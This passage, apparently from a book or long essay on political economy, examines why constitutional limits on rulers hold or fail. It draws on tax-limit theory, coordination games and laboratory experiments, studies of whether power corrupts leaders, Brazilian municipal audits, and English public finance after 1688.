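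Jonathan Rodden's *Reviving Leviathan* (2003) suggests one reason for the disagreement. Comparing countries over time, he found that decentralisation went with smaller government when local governments raised their own taxes, but with larger government when they relied on grants or shared revenue. This broadly fits Brennan and Buchanan's warning about tax cartels. But it does not show that governments are Leviathans, because voters who dislike taxes may prefer both local control and small budgets, and a well-meaning local government would also keep its taxes down if its taxpayers could leave.

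### Voters who want the spending

If governments grew because people wanted more schools and pensions, a tax limit fixed in advance would stop people from getting them. Brennan and Buchanan accept that a limit might become too tight over time, and that it would be hard to tell whether the public wanted to loosen it or politicians only wanted more money.

Supporters of fixed limits reply that what voters want in a particular year may differ from what they would choose as a permanent rule. Voters who see people out of work may support generous payments without considering how many others will come to depend on them. Supporters argue that voters would consider this if they were setting the payments for all future years. That may be true of some programmes, but nobody can observe what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. One could equally argue that the people who wrote the rule underestimated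 how much they would need help after losing their jobs.

### How a limit can backfire

Even voters who want lower taxes may not benefit from a limit. Brennan and Buchanan had suggested that their advice would still be broadly right if governments were more restrained than they assumed. Apolte keeps their assumption that the government is selfish but gives voters some power over it, and uses three models to show that the advice could then be wrong.

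In one of them, voters remove any government that makes the median voter (the one in the middle) too badly off. The government takes as much as it can without being removed. It chooses the taxes that do the least damage, because it can then collect more before voters turn against it. If the constitution caps one tax, the government raises another until voters will tolerate no more. It collects less than before, but voters gain nothing, because the extra deadweight loss cancels out their lower tax bill.

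In another model, the government wants a fixed amount of revenue, which depends on how much the public wants to spend on services. Suppose it wants £10 million and can tax two unrelated activities, one that responds like the broad base above and one that responds like the narrow base. Taxing the first at about 8.8 per cent and the second at about 4.4 per cent causes the smallest deadweight loss, about £0.48 million. If the constitution caps the first rate at 5 per cent, the government raises the second to 15 per cent. It still collects £10 million, but the loss rises to £1.25 million, so the limit makes taxpayers worse off.

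Apolte's remaining model concerns spending that makes the economy more productive. A new road may raise both wages and profits. A government that can tax both has reason to build every road worth its cost. If it can tax only profits, and profits are a third of income, it will build only roads that add at least £3 to output for every £1 they cost. This is the reverse of the car-tax example, since the government neglects worthwhile roads when it cannot tax enough of their benefits.

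Apolte presents these cases as examples and accepts that limits may sometimes work as Brennan and Buchanan hoped. A strict enough limit would reduce revenue. For example, if the constitution banned all taxes on the first activity, the government could raise at most £6.25 million from the second. But his examples undermine the comparison with flood defences, because a tax limit can do harm when elections already work fairly well.

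### Who would enforce the limit

Apolte assumes that governments obey the constitution, so his models show what could go wrong even if enforcement were perfect. Brennan and Buchanan also assume this, and write that their whole theory rests on the "belief, or faith" that constitutions can work. They say constitutional rules seem to have restrained governments in the past, but they set aside the question of why. They therefore have no answer to de Jasay's question about who would punish a government that broke the rules.

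This is a serious gap, because a tighter limit gives the government more to gain by breaking it. A government confined to the narrow base collects £6.25 million but could collect £25 million by ignoring the constitution. It could also get around the limit by borrowing, as Charles II did, or by ordering people to provide things at their own expense. Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge that a government could interfere with people more by regulating them than by spending twice as much. They think tax limits work much better against officials who want comforts for themselves than against those who want to do good, who they warn "may destroy us."

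It is also hard to see why a government that elections cannot restrain would always obey its constitution. If voters make it obey, they must still have some power over it after it takes office, and then Apolte's objection applies. Brennan and Buchanan could reply that voters find it easier to notice a forbidden tax than to judge whether the permitted taxes are too high. Someone who has never read a budget would probably notice the first tax ever charged on his home. But noticing it would protect him only if he and enough other people were willing and able to resist the tax.

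## The case that limits hold when others can punish a breach

North and Weingast argue that limits last because other people can punish a ruler for breaking them. This argument requires an explanation of why those people would act, since resisting a ruler is dangerous and everyone would rather leave it to someone else.

### What a reputation is worth

The mildest way to punish a ruler who breaks his word is to stop dealing with him. Suppose he could seize £100 from foreign merchants now, but they would then stay away and he would lose £10 a year in duties and loans for ever. If he discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, so that £105 next year is worth £100 to him today, the lost income is worth £10 ÷ 0.05, or £200, and he keeps his word. At 20 per cent it is worth only £50, so he takes the £100. At 10 per cent the lost income and the seizure are worth the same.

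A patient king may behave like an impatient one if he might lose his throne. Suppose he discounts at 5 per cent but also has a one in ten chance each year of losing it. The £10 a year is then worth only £60 to him, and he breaks his word. Even a yearly risk of 5 per cent would be enough to make him break it. Rulers in early modern Europe were often at war, which is why North and Weingast put little trust in reputation. They write that they have very seldom seen a ruler establish a commitment through good behaviour alone.

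Reputation also matters less to a ruler who can find new lenders. North and Weingast cite the economic historian John Veitch, who found that medieval states mostly honoured their debts but sometimes repudiated them when a more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a military order that also acted as bankers. *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage 2002) adds an argument from the economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff: a government that defaults on foreign lenders may still be able to insure against bad years by paying in advance, so it can manage without credit.

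North and Weingast want institutions that still restrain a ruler who stops caring about his reputation, such as a parliament whose consent he needs. But a king with soldiers could close the parliament, so it protects people only if they would defend it.

### Weingast's game

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects others to do. Its game has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2012) reports a laboratory version, in which a robbery takes 6 from the victim but gives the ruler only 3, because half is wasted. The robbery fails only if both groups resist.

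Suppose each group starts with 8, resisting costs 1, and the ruler tries to rob B.

| | B yields | B resists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stands aside | A has 8, B has 2 | A has 8, B has 1 |
| A helps | A has 7, B has 2 | A has 7, B has 7 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it stands aside. B can work this out, so it yields and keeps 2 rather than resisting alone and keeping 1. The robbery succeeds and leaves the two groups with 10 between them, although they would have had 14 if both had resisted.

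A may choose to help if it could be the next victim. Helping costs it 1 now, and a later robbery would cost it 6. A does better to help if standing aside adds more than one sixth to its chance of being robbed later, after discounting for the delay. An added chance of one in four is an expected loss of 1.5, which is more than the 1 it costs to help, but an added chance of one in ten is a loss of only 0.6. A group that shares the ruler's religion may put its chance of being robbed close to zero, and so see little reason to help. A group that expects him to rob it whatever it does has no reason to help either.

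The ruler can also pay A to stand aside. If he gives A 1 of the 3 he gains, A has 9 when it stands aside and 7 when it joins a successful defence. A now gives up 2 by helping, so helping is worthwhile only if its added chance of being robbed exceeds one third.

Weingast's solution is for each group to punish the other for standing aside. If A deserts B, B never helps A again, and the ruler, knowing nobody will resist, robs both groups from then on. A would gain 2 in the first year by taking the bribe but lose 6 in every later year. Cason and Mui calculate that A will help as long as it values next year's income at more than a quarter of this year's. Almost anyone is that patient. A ruler who expects both groups to resist has no reason to try to rob either one.

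This is an answer to de Jasay's chain of punishments, in which every enforcer needs another enforcer behind him. A and B can instead punish each other. Each resists the ruler to avoid being abandoned by the other, so they need no enforcer above them.

But the ruler can also rob B every year if each group expects the other to stand aside, because neither then gains by resisting alone. The game therefore explains how limited government is possible but does not predict which countries will have it. Without separate evidence of what people expected of each other, it could fit almost any history.

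### What a written rule adds

Even groups that are willing to help each other may disagree about when the ruler has gone too far. Suppose merchants object most to customs duties that nobody voted for, while landowners object most to soldiers living in their houses. A king can impose the duties and house the soldiers, and face only one of the two groups each time.

A written rule can help by marking the point at which everyone acts. If it forbids any tax without parliament's consent, merchants and landowners can both recognise a breach, and each group knows that the other does too. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, call this a focal point, a choice people make because they expect others to make it.

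Suppose the ruler in the game robs both groups at once. Each group ends up with 7 if both resist, 1 if it resists alone and 2 if it yields. A group should therefore resist if it thinks the other has more than a one in six chance of resisting. A rule that raises that estimate from one in ten to one in two makes resistance worthwhile without changing anyone's military strength.

A rule against "unreasonable" taxes would be hard to enforce, because the groups that could punish a breach would still have to agree on what is reasonable. Weingast (2005) observes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises. This may be partly because a crisis gives people a recent example of something they all refuse to accept again.

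Dragu and Polborn (2013) apply similar reasoning to the officials who carry out a ruler's orders. An officer who alone refuses to seize someone's goods may lose his job, but if most refuse, the ruler may be unable to replace them. Well-known legal limits can lead each officer to expect the others to refuse. De Jasay was right that a king commands the state's armed force, but the king does so through people who watch one another. If they expect everyone else to obey, they have good reason to obey as well.

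A ruler may even want people around him who can remove him. A man trying to take the throne needs supporters, and they will fight for him only if they expect a reward afterwards. Once he has won, he may be tempted to cheat them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a contender can recruit more supporters if they form a court that could bring him down for cheating. He therefore has a selfish reason to accept this limit, but it protects his supporters, who may be happy for him to rob everyone else.

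### Robbery in the laboratory

Cason and Mui tested the game on students at two universities, who played for real money. One student in each group of three chose whether to rob the others, who then chose whether to resist. A robber who spared one of them could give that student part of the money. In some sessions, the other two students could first send each other a private, nonbinding message saying whether they intended to resist. The table shows the share of later rounds in which the robber attacked someone.

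| | Without messages | With messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New group every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 67.4% | Below 45% |

Repeated dealings helped less than Weingast's solution might suggest. When groups stayed together for a random number of rounds, eight on average, the rate without messages was 87.9 per cent, not significantly different from the rate with a new group every round.

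The message from the student who had been spared mattered most. When both students said they would resist, both did so between 48 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on how long groups stayed together. When the spared student did not promise to resist, joint resistance happened in at most 4 per cent of cases.

The robbers also discouraged help in a way Weingast had not considered, by attacking whoever had helped. In the eight-round games where robbery persisted, there were nine cases in which only the spared student resisted the first attack. In eight of them, the robber attacked that student next. Helping can therefore increase A's chance of being robbed, which reverses the calculation about the one-sixth threshold. When Cason and Mui shuffled the players' labels so that the robber could not tell who had helped, the rate of joint resistance in later rounds rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent.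 In a 2015 follow-up, they had small groups make each decision instead of individuals, and found the same rates of robbery and resistance.

These students risked only a few dollars and could not go to prison. The robbers also could not read or block the messages, as real rulers often try to do. Cason and Mui mention that the Chinese government had ordered microblog users to register under their real names. Their experiment is better evidence about what makes resistance easier than about how often it succeeds against a government.

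### Madison's rival office-holders

In *Federalist 51*, his 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, Madison argued that the government should contain people whose own interests would lead them to resist a breach of its limits. He did not want to rely on scattered citizens to organise themselves each time. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A president who cares little about the Constitution may still veto a bill that weakens his office, because he likes having power. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it into two houses chosen in different ways. The states and the federal government would also check each other. He still regarded elections as the main control and called the rest "auxiliary precautions."

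James Madison had little faith in written prohibitions, which he called "parchment barriers". In a letter to Thomas Jefferson, which Levinson (2011) quotes in *Parchment and Politics*, he predicted that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, no written rule would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's imprisonment. Abraham Lincoln suspended it in 1861, at the start of the Civil War.

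Levinson points out that Madison's design works only if office-holders have interests that match the Constitution's limits and their opponents cannot easily abolish or take over their offices. Madison did not explain how to secure either condition. If a majority would ignore a ban on a tax, it might also ignore the senate that blocks the tax or the judges who uphold the ban.

Levinson thinks rules about who decides may last longer than rules about what they decide. A plausible reason is that a group that loses one vote in a legislature may win the next, which gives it some reason to keep the legislature, while a tax ceiling hurts the same group every year.

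De Jasay objected that dividing offices leaves the guns under one command. Madison had a partial answer in *Federalist 46*. He estimated that the federal government could support an army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, and that the states could oppose it with nearly half a million armed citizens. De Jasay could not imagine such a separately controlled force inside a single government. But Madison's answer depended on the numbers and weapons of the time, and presidents have since gained the power to take command of the states' forces.

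### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson extend the idea of balance to society as a whole. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that liberty lasts only where the state and society are both strong. This corridor lies between what they call a despotic Leviathan, where the state is much stronger than society, and an absent Leviathan, where the state is much weaker and people live under feuds or rigid custom.

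They think the balance changes over time. A government that learns to register land and collect taxes gives people more reason to organise, for example through unions or newspapers, and an organised public asks the government to do more, which requires more officials. If both keep up, each becomes stronger. If one side falls too far behind, it may stop trying, and the gap then grows on its own. In ancient Athens, one of their examples, citizens built a more capable state but could also vote to banish a powerful man for ten years.

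A government can be strong enough to protect property and still face a public able to resist it, which offers a possible way out of Weingast's dilemma. But a society's strength is hard to measure. If historians infer it from the fact that the government stayed within limits, they assume what they set out to explain. They need separate evidence, such as whether people could meet freely, refuse to pay taxes or arm themselves.

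### Rights in exchange for revenue

Several scholars trace limits on rulers to the rulers' need for money. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers preparing for war had to take soldiers, food and money from people who resisted. Rulers used force against some and made deals that gave others assemblies, courts and rights.

Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that a ruler has most reason to bargain with people who can move or hide their wealth. Suppose merchants own goods worth £1,000. If the king demands 40 per cent by force, they hide three quarters of the goods and he collects £100. If he asks for 15 per cent and gives them a say over taxes and spending, they may declare everything, in which case he collects £150. A landowner cannot hide fields worth £1,000, so the king can take £400 from him without offering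 him anything in return.

Brennan and Buchanan wanted to restrict governments to taxes that people could avoid, because such taxes raise less. Another advantage, by Bates and Lien's reasoning, is that people who can avoid a tax may be able to demand political rights in return for paying it.

The king still has to keep the bargain after he has the money. North and Weingast accept that he can often raise more revenue by offering people some security, but they do not think this is enough to make him behave consistently. Margaret Levi, a political scientist, suggested part of an answer in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). Collecting taxes is much cheaper when most people pay without being forced, and they are more willing to do so if they believe that the ruler keeps his side of the bargain and that their neighbours are paying too. If the king cheats, people will hide more of their goods from him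 the following year.

The threat to withhold taxes restrains a ruler only while he needs next year's revenue. A king about to lose a war is in the same position as the ruler who discounts the future at 20 per cent, and a ruler with enough oil income may never need to bargain. The bargain also does the least for people who have little to withhold.

### Enforcers who gain from the breach

People who can punish a ruler may prefer to share in what he takes. Stasavage makes this point about parliaments. Suppose a state pays its lenders out of a tax on land. A parliament of landowners could stop paying the lenders and cut its members' taxes. A second chamber would add another veto player, whose agreement is needed to change policy, but it would give the lenders no more protection if landowners filled it too. A single chamber would be enough to protect them if they controlled it.

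More vetoes can even make default more likely. If revenue falls short, the state can pay its debts only by raising taxes or cutting spending, so anyone who can block both can cause a default. Stasavage also mentions a 1715 proposal to limit the French monarchy in order to make it easier to repudiate the royal debt. He still thinks more veto players improve credibility on average. Lenders in a minority can protect themselves by joining a coalition that needs their support on other matters, such as religion or war, provided its members vote together.

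The people who enforce a limit can also use it to keep harming others. Before the American Civil War, politicians kept a balance between free and slave states, which gave the South a veto over national policy. Weingast argues in *American Civil War Project* that this made the national government's promise not to attack slavery credible, and that most Northerners did not try to attack it because they expected to fail. The limit worked much as the theory predicts, but it protected slaveholders, who had power in Washington, from a government that might have freed the politically powerless people they enslaved.

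### When the balance shifts

A bargain between two sides may fail if one is about to become much stronger. Powell (2004) shows that large, rapid changes in relative power can lead to conflict even when both sides would do better with a peaceful agreement.

Suppose a king and his nobles share £100 a year. If the nobles rebelled now, they could expect £50 a year for ever and the king would be left with £30, because fighting destroys the rest. Next year the king will have a larger army, and a rebellion would get the nobles only £20 a year. Both sides would be better off than under a rebellion now if he gave the nobles £55 a year for ever. But the nobles know that once he has the army, he need give them only £20. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, rebelling now is worth £550 to them. Even if he gives them the whole £100 this year, peace is worth only £300, so they rebel.

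If rebelling next year would still get them £49 a year, he could keep the peace by paying them £60 now. When change is slow, they can adjust the bargain as it happens. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI able to make every kind of decision as well as people could quickly push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving the state far more control or private groups the power to ignore it.

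The balance between the American states shifted as settlement moved west. Compromises in 1820 and 1850 renewed it, but an attempt at another compromise failed in 1861, and the Civil War began. In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Mittal and Weingast (2013) judge that American constitutional democracy had become self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery.

Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 would have failed within 16 years. They argue that a democracy survives only if everyone with the power to overthrow it has a reason not to, including a government that has just lost an election. Jacobi and her colleagues add that this condition is easier to meet when less is at stake in politics. A party that expects to keep its property after losing has less reason to support a coup. Brennan and Buchanan's tax limits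 could help by reducing what the winners can take from the losers, but the losers would still have to believe that the winners will obey the limits.

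## Does power change the people who hold it?

In a letter of 5 April 1887, reproduced in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, the English historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." People now quote the sentence as a law of psychology, although Acton was arguing about how to write history. If it is also true as psychology, a country cannot assume that a ruler who keeps his word today will still want to keep it after ten years in office.

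### Acton's letter

Mandell Creighton, a Church of England clergyman, had written a history of the papacy, and Acton, a Catholic, had reviewed it. Acton thought Creighton was far too kind to the medieval popes who set up the Inquisition. He rejected the idea that historians should judge popes and kings "with a favourable presumption that they did no wrong". If historians presumed anything, he thought, they should presume wrongdoing, and more strongly the more power a person had held.

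Acton wanted historians to condemn powerful people because such people escape the courts. He had heard that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and that William III ordered a minister to wipe out a Scottish clan. Nobody could put either monarch on trial.

His examples don't show that power made these rulers worse, because we don't know how they would have behaved without it. The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a text that the online library Eliohs reproduces, also noticed that people can use the dictum to excuse a ruler as easily as to condemn him, because a ruler seems less to blame if office corrupts whoever holds it.

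Acton also wrote that great men are "almost always bad men", even when they have influence but no authority. This suggests that many were bad before they took office. His complaint about the courts suggests another explanation, that rulers do wrong because nobody can punish them.

### Change, selection and opportunity

Suppose a town's treasurer steals from it. Power may have changed him, so that he takes money in his tenth year that he would have refused in his first. Or he may have wanted the job because he was already a thief. He may also be no worse than his neighbours, who would have stolen too if they had had access to the money and nobody had checked the accounts.

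A town that chose its treasurers by lottery would stop thieves from seeking the job, and counting the money every night would remove most of the opportunity to steal. To find out whether power had changed a treasurer, the town would have to compare his behavior with how he acted under the same temptation before he took the job, or see whether he stayed dishonest after he left it.

Comparing officials with other people cannot separate these explanations. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues make this point about selection in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), and avoid the problem by giving power to people at random. But random appointment does not separate change from opportunity, since a person who receives power also faces new temptations.

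### Supervisors with the power to punish

The psychologist David Kipnis ran one of the best-known early experiments on whether power changes people in 1972. In Kipnis's experiment, 28 business students supervised workers in a simulated task (MacLellan, 2013, *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*). Half of the students could give raises, deduct pay or transfer workers, while the others could only use persuasion.

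The supervisors with these powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 of them. This is not very surprising, because people with more tools will probably use some of them. Kipnis's findings about attitudes are better evidence that power changes people. The powerful supervisors rated their workers lower and were less likely to credit them with motivation of their own. Only 35 per cent wanted to meet their worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79 per cent of the other supervisors. But with 14 people in each group, the difference is about six people.

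MacLellan could not find a published replication of Kipnis's 1972 study, and neither could the journal editors and other specialists he asked. In his own pilot, supervisors who had formal powers used them in only one of 16 attempts to influence a worker. His study was an undergraduate thesis with 28 attempts in total, too few to overturn Kipnis's result. Still, we should not treat the 1972 figures as a measure of how managers generally behave.

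### Leaders who divide money

Bendahan and colleagues studied power in an experiment with real money at stake. They recruited 478 business students at a Swiss university and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision, which the followers could not influence. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could give up 10 points to give each follower 20 more, or gain 50 points by taking 60 from the followers as a group. Some leaders could also choose to gain 150 points at a cost of 180 to the followers.

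The experimenters varied power by giving leaders one follower or three, and three options or four. They counted a leader as corrupt if he chose either of the options that destroyed money. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later used the same design and analysed the choices of 149 leaders at another European university (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table shows the share of leaders who chose a destructive option, using estimates from the Swiss experiment and raw counts from the later one.

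| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Having more options had an effect in both experiments, but having more followers had an effect only in the first. The effect of options was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders they had left out because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. They suggest that leaders may behave better when they can identify their followers.

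Neither effect requires a change in the leader's character. Suppose breaking a norm makes a leader feel as bad as losing 100 points, however much he takes. With the same conscience, he will refuse to break it for 50 points but break it for 150. Adding followers also changes the moral choice, because a leader who gains 50 points takes 60 from a single follower but only 20 from each of three. Some leaders may have thought that spreading the loss made it less harmful.

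Giurge and colleagues found more direct evidence of change. Before the leaders chose a payout, they answered questions about unrelated moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose. Leaders with three followers scored 6 to 7 points lower for reasoning from general principles, on a scale from 0 to 100 where the average was 39. This drop is harder to explain by temptation, since the dilemmas had nothing to do with the money. It is much less clear whether the drop made the leaders more selfish, because that link disappeared in several versions of the analysis.

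### Breaking a rule they had endorsed

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues asked students what a responsible leader should do before telling them who would lead. Only about 3 per cent chose the option that destroyed money. The experimenters announced this result to everyone and then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. All began with one follower and three options. Of these leaders, 72 were randomly chosen to receive two more followers in the second stage and a more destructive option in the third.

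Among leaders who had not endorsed taking the money, 81 per cent of those with extra power took it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 per cent of those without. The estimated chance that a leader would take the money in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 to 25 and then 39 per cent in the group with extra power, but stayed near 14 per cent in the other group.

The 53 per cent matters almost as much as the difference between the groups, because these leaders had very little power and most of them still broke a rule they had just supported when they could gain from it and nobody could punish them. The largest increase in the high-power group also came when the new option tripled what a leader could gain. The experimenters never took the extra power away, so we cannot tell whether it had any lasting effect.

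Bendahan and colleagues also found that corruption grew fastest among powerful leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) proposes that power may increase people's sense of entitlement, especially when their testosterone is high. But Bendahan and colleagues measured the students' testosterone without altering it, so something else that tends to accompany high testosterone could have caused the faster growth in corruption.

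### Whether good character protects people

In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues argue that power brings out values people already have. They measured moral identity, meaning how much someone cares about being fair, generous and so on. People with a strong moral identity acted less selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a weak one acted more selfishly.

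Smithsonian's *Why Power Corrupts* describes a study of 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates. The researchers had some participants write about a time when they had power, to make them feel powerful, while others wrote about an ordinary day. Each undergraduate could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500, and taking more points gave them a better chance of winning $100.

MacLellan describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) let people divide work between themselves and absent partners. Those who usually thought about what they could get from others gave their partners more of the work, while those who usually thought about others' needs took more of it themselves.

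Bendahan and colleagues, however, found that students who scored high for honesty were less selfish at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of more power. These results may be compatible, since honesty and moral identity are different measures, and one study used memories of power while the other gave people real power over money. Participants who are asked to write about power may also guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly, a problem that Sturm and Antonakis (2014) discuss in *Interpersonal Power*. The evidence that decent people resist the temptations of office is therefore weaker than the evidence that larger temptations lead more people to give in.

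### From students to rulers

The leaders in the first Swiss experiment earned about $16 on average, and those in the second about $59. A finance minister might be able to steal millions, but he could also lose his career or go to prison. Higher stakes could therefore make misconduct more or less common than in the laboratory. The students also held power for only minutes, so the experiments did not test the effects of being flattered for twenty years.

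In the experiments, followers could not remove their leaders and the leaders' choices were anonymous, conditions closer to absolute rule than to modern government. The results are a reasonable guide to how ordinary young people behave when nobody can hold them to account, but most mayors and presidents face at least some risk of exposure. Politicians have also usually competed for their positions, and we cannot learn what sort of person competes from an experiment that appoints leaders at random.

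Taking power away from people does not guarantee honesty either. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power tell more lies to promote themselves. A weak official's lie may do less damage than a strong one's, but that would be because he has less power, not because he is more honest.

### Mayors in Brazil

Brazil offers better evidence about real officials. Its federal government audits how randomly chosen municipalities spend federal money, and its mayors may serve only two consecutive terms. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2010) used the audit reports to compare mayors who could stand for re-election with mayors who could not. Those who could stand again misappropriated 27 per cent less.

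The obvious explanation is that mayors behave better when they have something to lose. But mayors in a second term have also held power for longer, so Acton might have predicted the same result. Selection is a less likely explanation. If voters tend to reject the worst mayors, those who win a second term should be more honest than average, which would make the gap smaller.

According to the version published in 2011, the gap was larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption. This makes sense if elections partly replace the courts as a deterrent. The gap was also larger where people had less access to information, which is more puzzling because voters cannot punish corruption they don't hear about.

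Random audits provide a cleaner test, because the municipalities picked by lottery should be similar to the rest. Avis, Ferraz and Finan, in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, estimate that the audits reduced corruption by R$567,135 per municipality each year, including the effect on neighbouring places. The average municipality received R$15 million a year in federal transfers, and auditors found that about 30 per cent of the money they examined had been lost to corruption. At that rate, a municipality would lose R$4.5 million a year, so the audits prevented roughly an eighth of the loss, which is worthwhile but leaves most of the corruption in place.

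Audits can reduce corruption by leading voters to replace corrupt mayors or by deterring those who stay. An earlier study of the programme, summarised in DemocracySpot's *Does access to information enhance accountability?*, found that audits reduced mayors' chances of re-election by about 20 per cent, and by more in places with a radio station. But Avis, Ferraz and Finan attribute most of the fall in corruption to consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. Power may still have changed the mayors' characters, because someone corrupted by power can also fear prison.

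### Choosing leaders and checking them

A country needs more than good candidates to limit corruption. Suppose that out of 100 mayors, 20 would steal whatever the risk, 50 would steal only if they expected to get away with it, and 30 would never steal. Without audits, 70 would steal, but if audits deterred all 50 who worry about being caught, only 20 would.

Now suppose the country has no audits but screens its candidates, and replaces half of the 20 determined thieves with people from the other two groups. About 66 mayors still steal, because most of the replacements also steal when it is safe. Screening achieves little by itself in this example, but adding it to audits halves the number of mayors who steal, from 20 to 10. If years in power also turn some honest mayors into thieves, screening them only before they take office becomes less useful over time.

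Rules about who may stand for office, how parties choose candidates and who pays for their campaigns can therefore matter even where auditors and courts work well. The two kinds of remedy may also help each other, because an office with little to steal should attract fewer thieves, though the Brazilian studies do not test this.

A ban on re-election limits how long power can corrupt a politician, but the comparison of Brazilian mayors suggests that politicians who cannot stand again may steal more, because they no longer need voters' support. A country with term limits may therefore need stronger courts and audits during a leader's final term.

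Brazil's mayors also have a federal government above them, which can send auditors they did not appoint. Their behaviour is good evidence that outside checks can restrain officials, but a national government has nobody above it to send auditors.

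## England after 1688: did limiting the Crown work?

In seventeenth-century England, Parliament tried to check the king from below. It mostly failed before the revolution of 1688 and seemed to succeed afterwards. North and Weingast based their theory of limited government on this difference.

### How the Stuarts raised money

James I became the first Stuart king of England in 1603. People expected a king to pay for government out of his own income, such as rents and customs duties, and to ask Parliament for taxes mainly in wartime. But the king's own income was too small. In 1617 James received £450,000 and spent £486,000. Elizabeth I had already sold a quarter of the Crown's lands to pay for a war. North and Weingast describe how James sold another quarter and his son Charles I sold the rest, although every sale reduced the Crown's future rents.

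Both kings also demanded loans. In 1617 James borrowed about £96,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the year was up, he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624 without the lenders' agreement and did not repay them until 1628. When Charles demanded another loan in 1626, his officials imprisoned some who refused and selected others for military service abroad.

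James broke smaller promises too. He offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. Charles collected customs duties that Parliament had not granted him, and in 1640 his government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping.

Parliament would not grant more money unless Charles I accepted limits on his power. He refused and looked for money elsewhere, which gave Parliament more to complain about. The quarrel led to civil war, and in 1649 Parliament's side beheaded him. North and Weingast think the king's opponents would probably have lost if he had started with a standing army.

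The monarchy returned in 1660. Charles II and James II later tried to control Parliament by issuing new charters to the towns that elected its members. In the mid-1680s these towns elected 104 members, only one of them from the Whigs, the party that had tried to keep James from the throne. James then turned on his own supporters too, and they joined the Whigs in removing him.

### The settlement and the loans that followed

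James's daughter Mary and her Dutch husband, William III, took the throne in 1689. The Bill of Rights barred the Crown from collecting a tax for longer than Parliament had granted it, or keeping a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament audited spending more often and assigned a new tax to pay the interest on each long-term loan.

In 1694 the government sought to borrow £1.2 million and invited the lenders to form the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. Lenders took up the whole loan within two weeks, though the government had feared that few would subscribe.

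Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 (2 to 3 per cent of national product) to nearly £17 million in 1697 (about 40 per cent). Yet the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent at the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent by the 1730s. Lenders normally charge more when a borrower wants much more money, so North and Weingast conclude from the falling rates that lenders had come to trust the government.

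### What interest rates can show

Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2004), in a reply also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that in the decades after 1688 the risk premium on British debt (the extra interest lenders demand because a borrower might default) stayed high and even rose. British interest rates also rose and fell with Dutch ones, so the new constitution may not explain the whole fall in British rates.

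Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, call the evidence on interest rates a red herring. A higher rate makes default more tempting, so lenders who distrust a king mostly lend him less. A rise in trust will therefore show up mainly as larger loans rather than lower rates.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, mostly agrees. He adds that historians cannot observe a market interest rate on long-term loans to the Crown before 1693, because nobody made such loans voluntarily. Lenders at first charged about 13.5 per cent, perhaps because the borrower was new to them, but by 1699 they were charging 8.5 per cent. Rates on short-term loans fell less, from about 10 per cent to between 7 and 9 per cent.

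This answers Sussman and Yafeh well, but it also weakens the original argument. If high interest rates after 1688 don't prove that lenders distrusted the government, the later fall in rates is weaker evidence that they came to trust it. The main evidence left is the amount the government borrowed, and William wanted to borrow more than James because he was at war with France. But a king's need for money doesn't make lenders supply it. Charles II needed money for a war in 1672 and ended up suspending payment on his debts.

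### Whose property was at risk?

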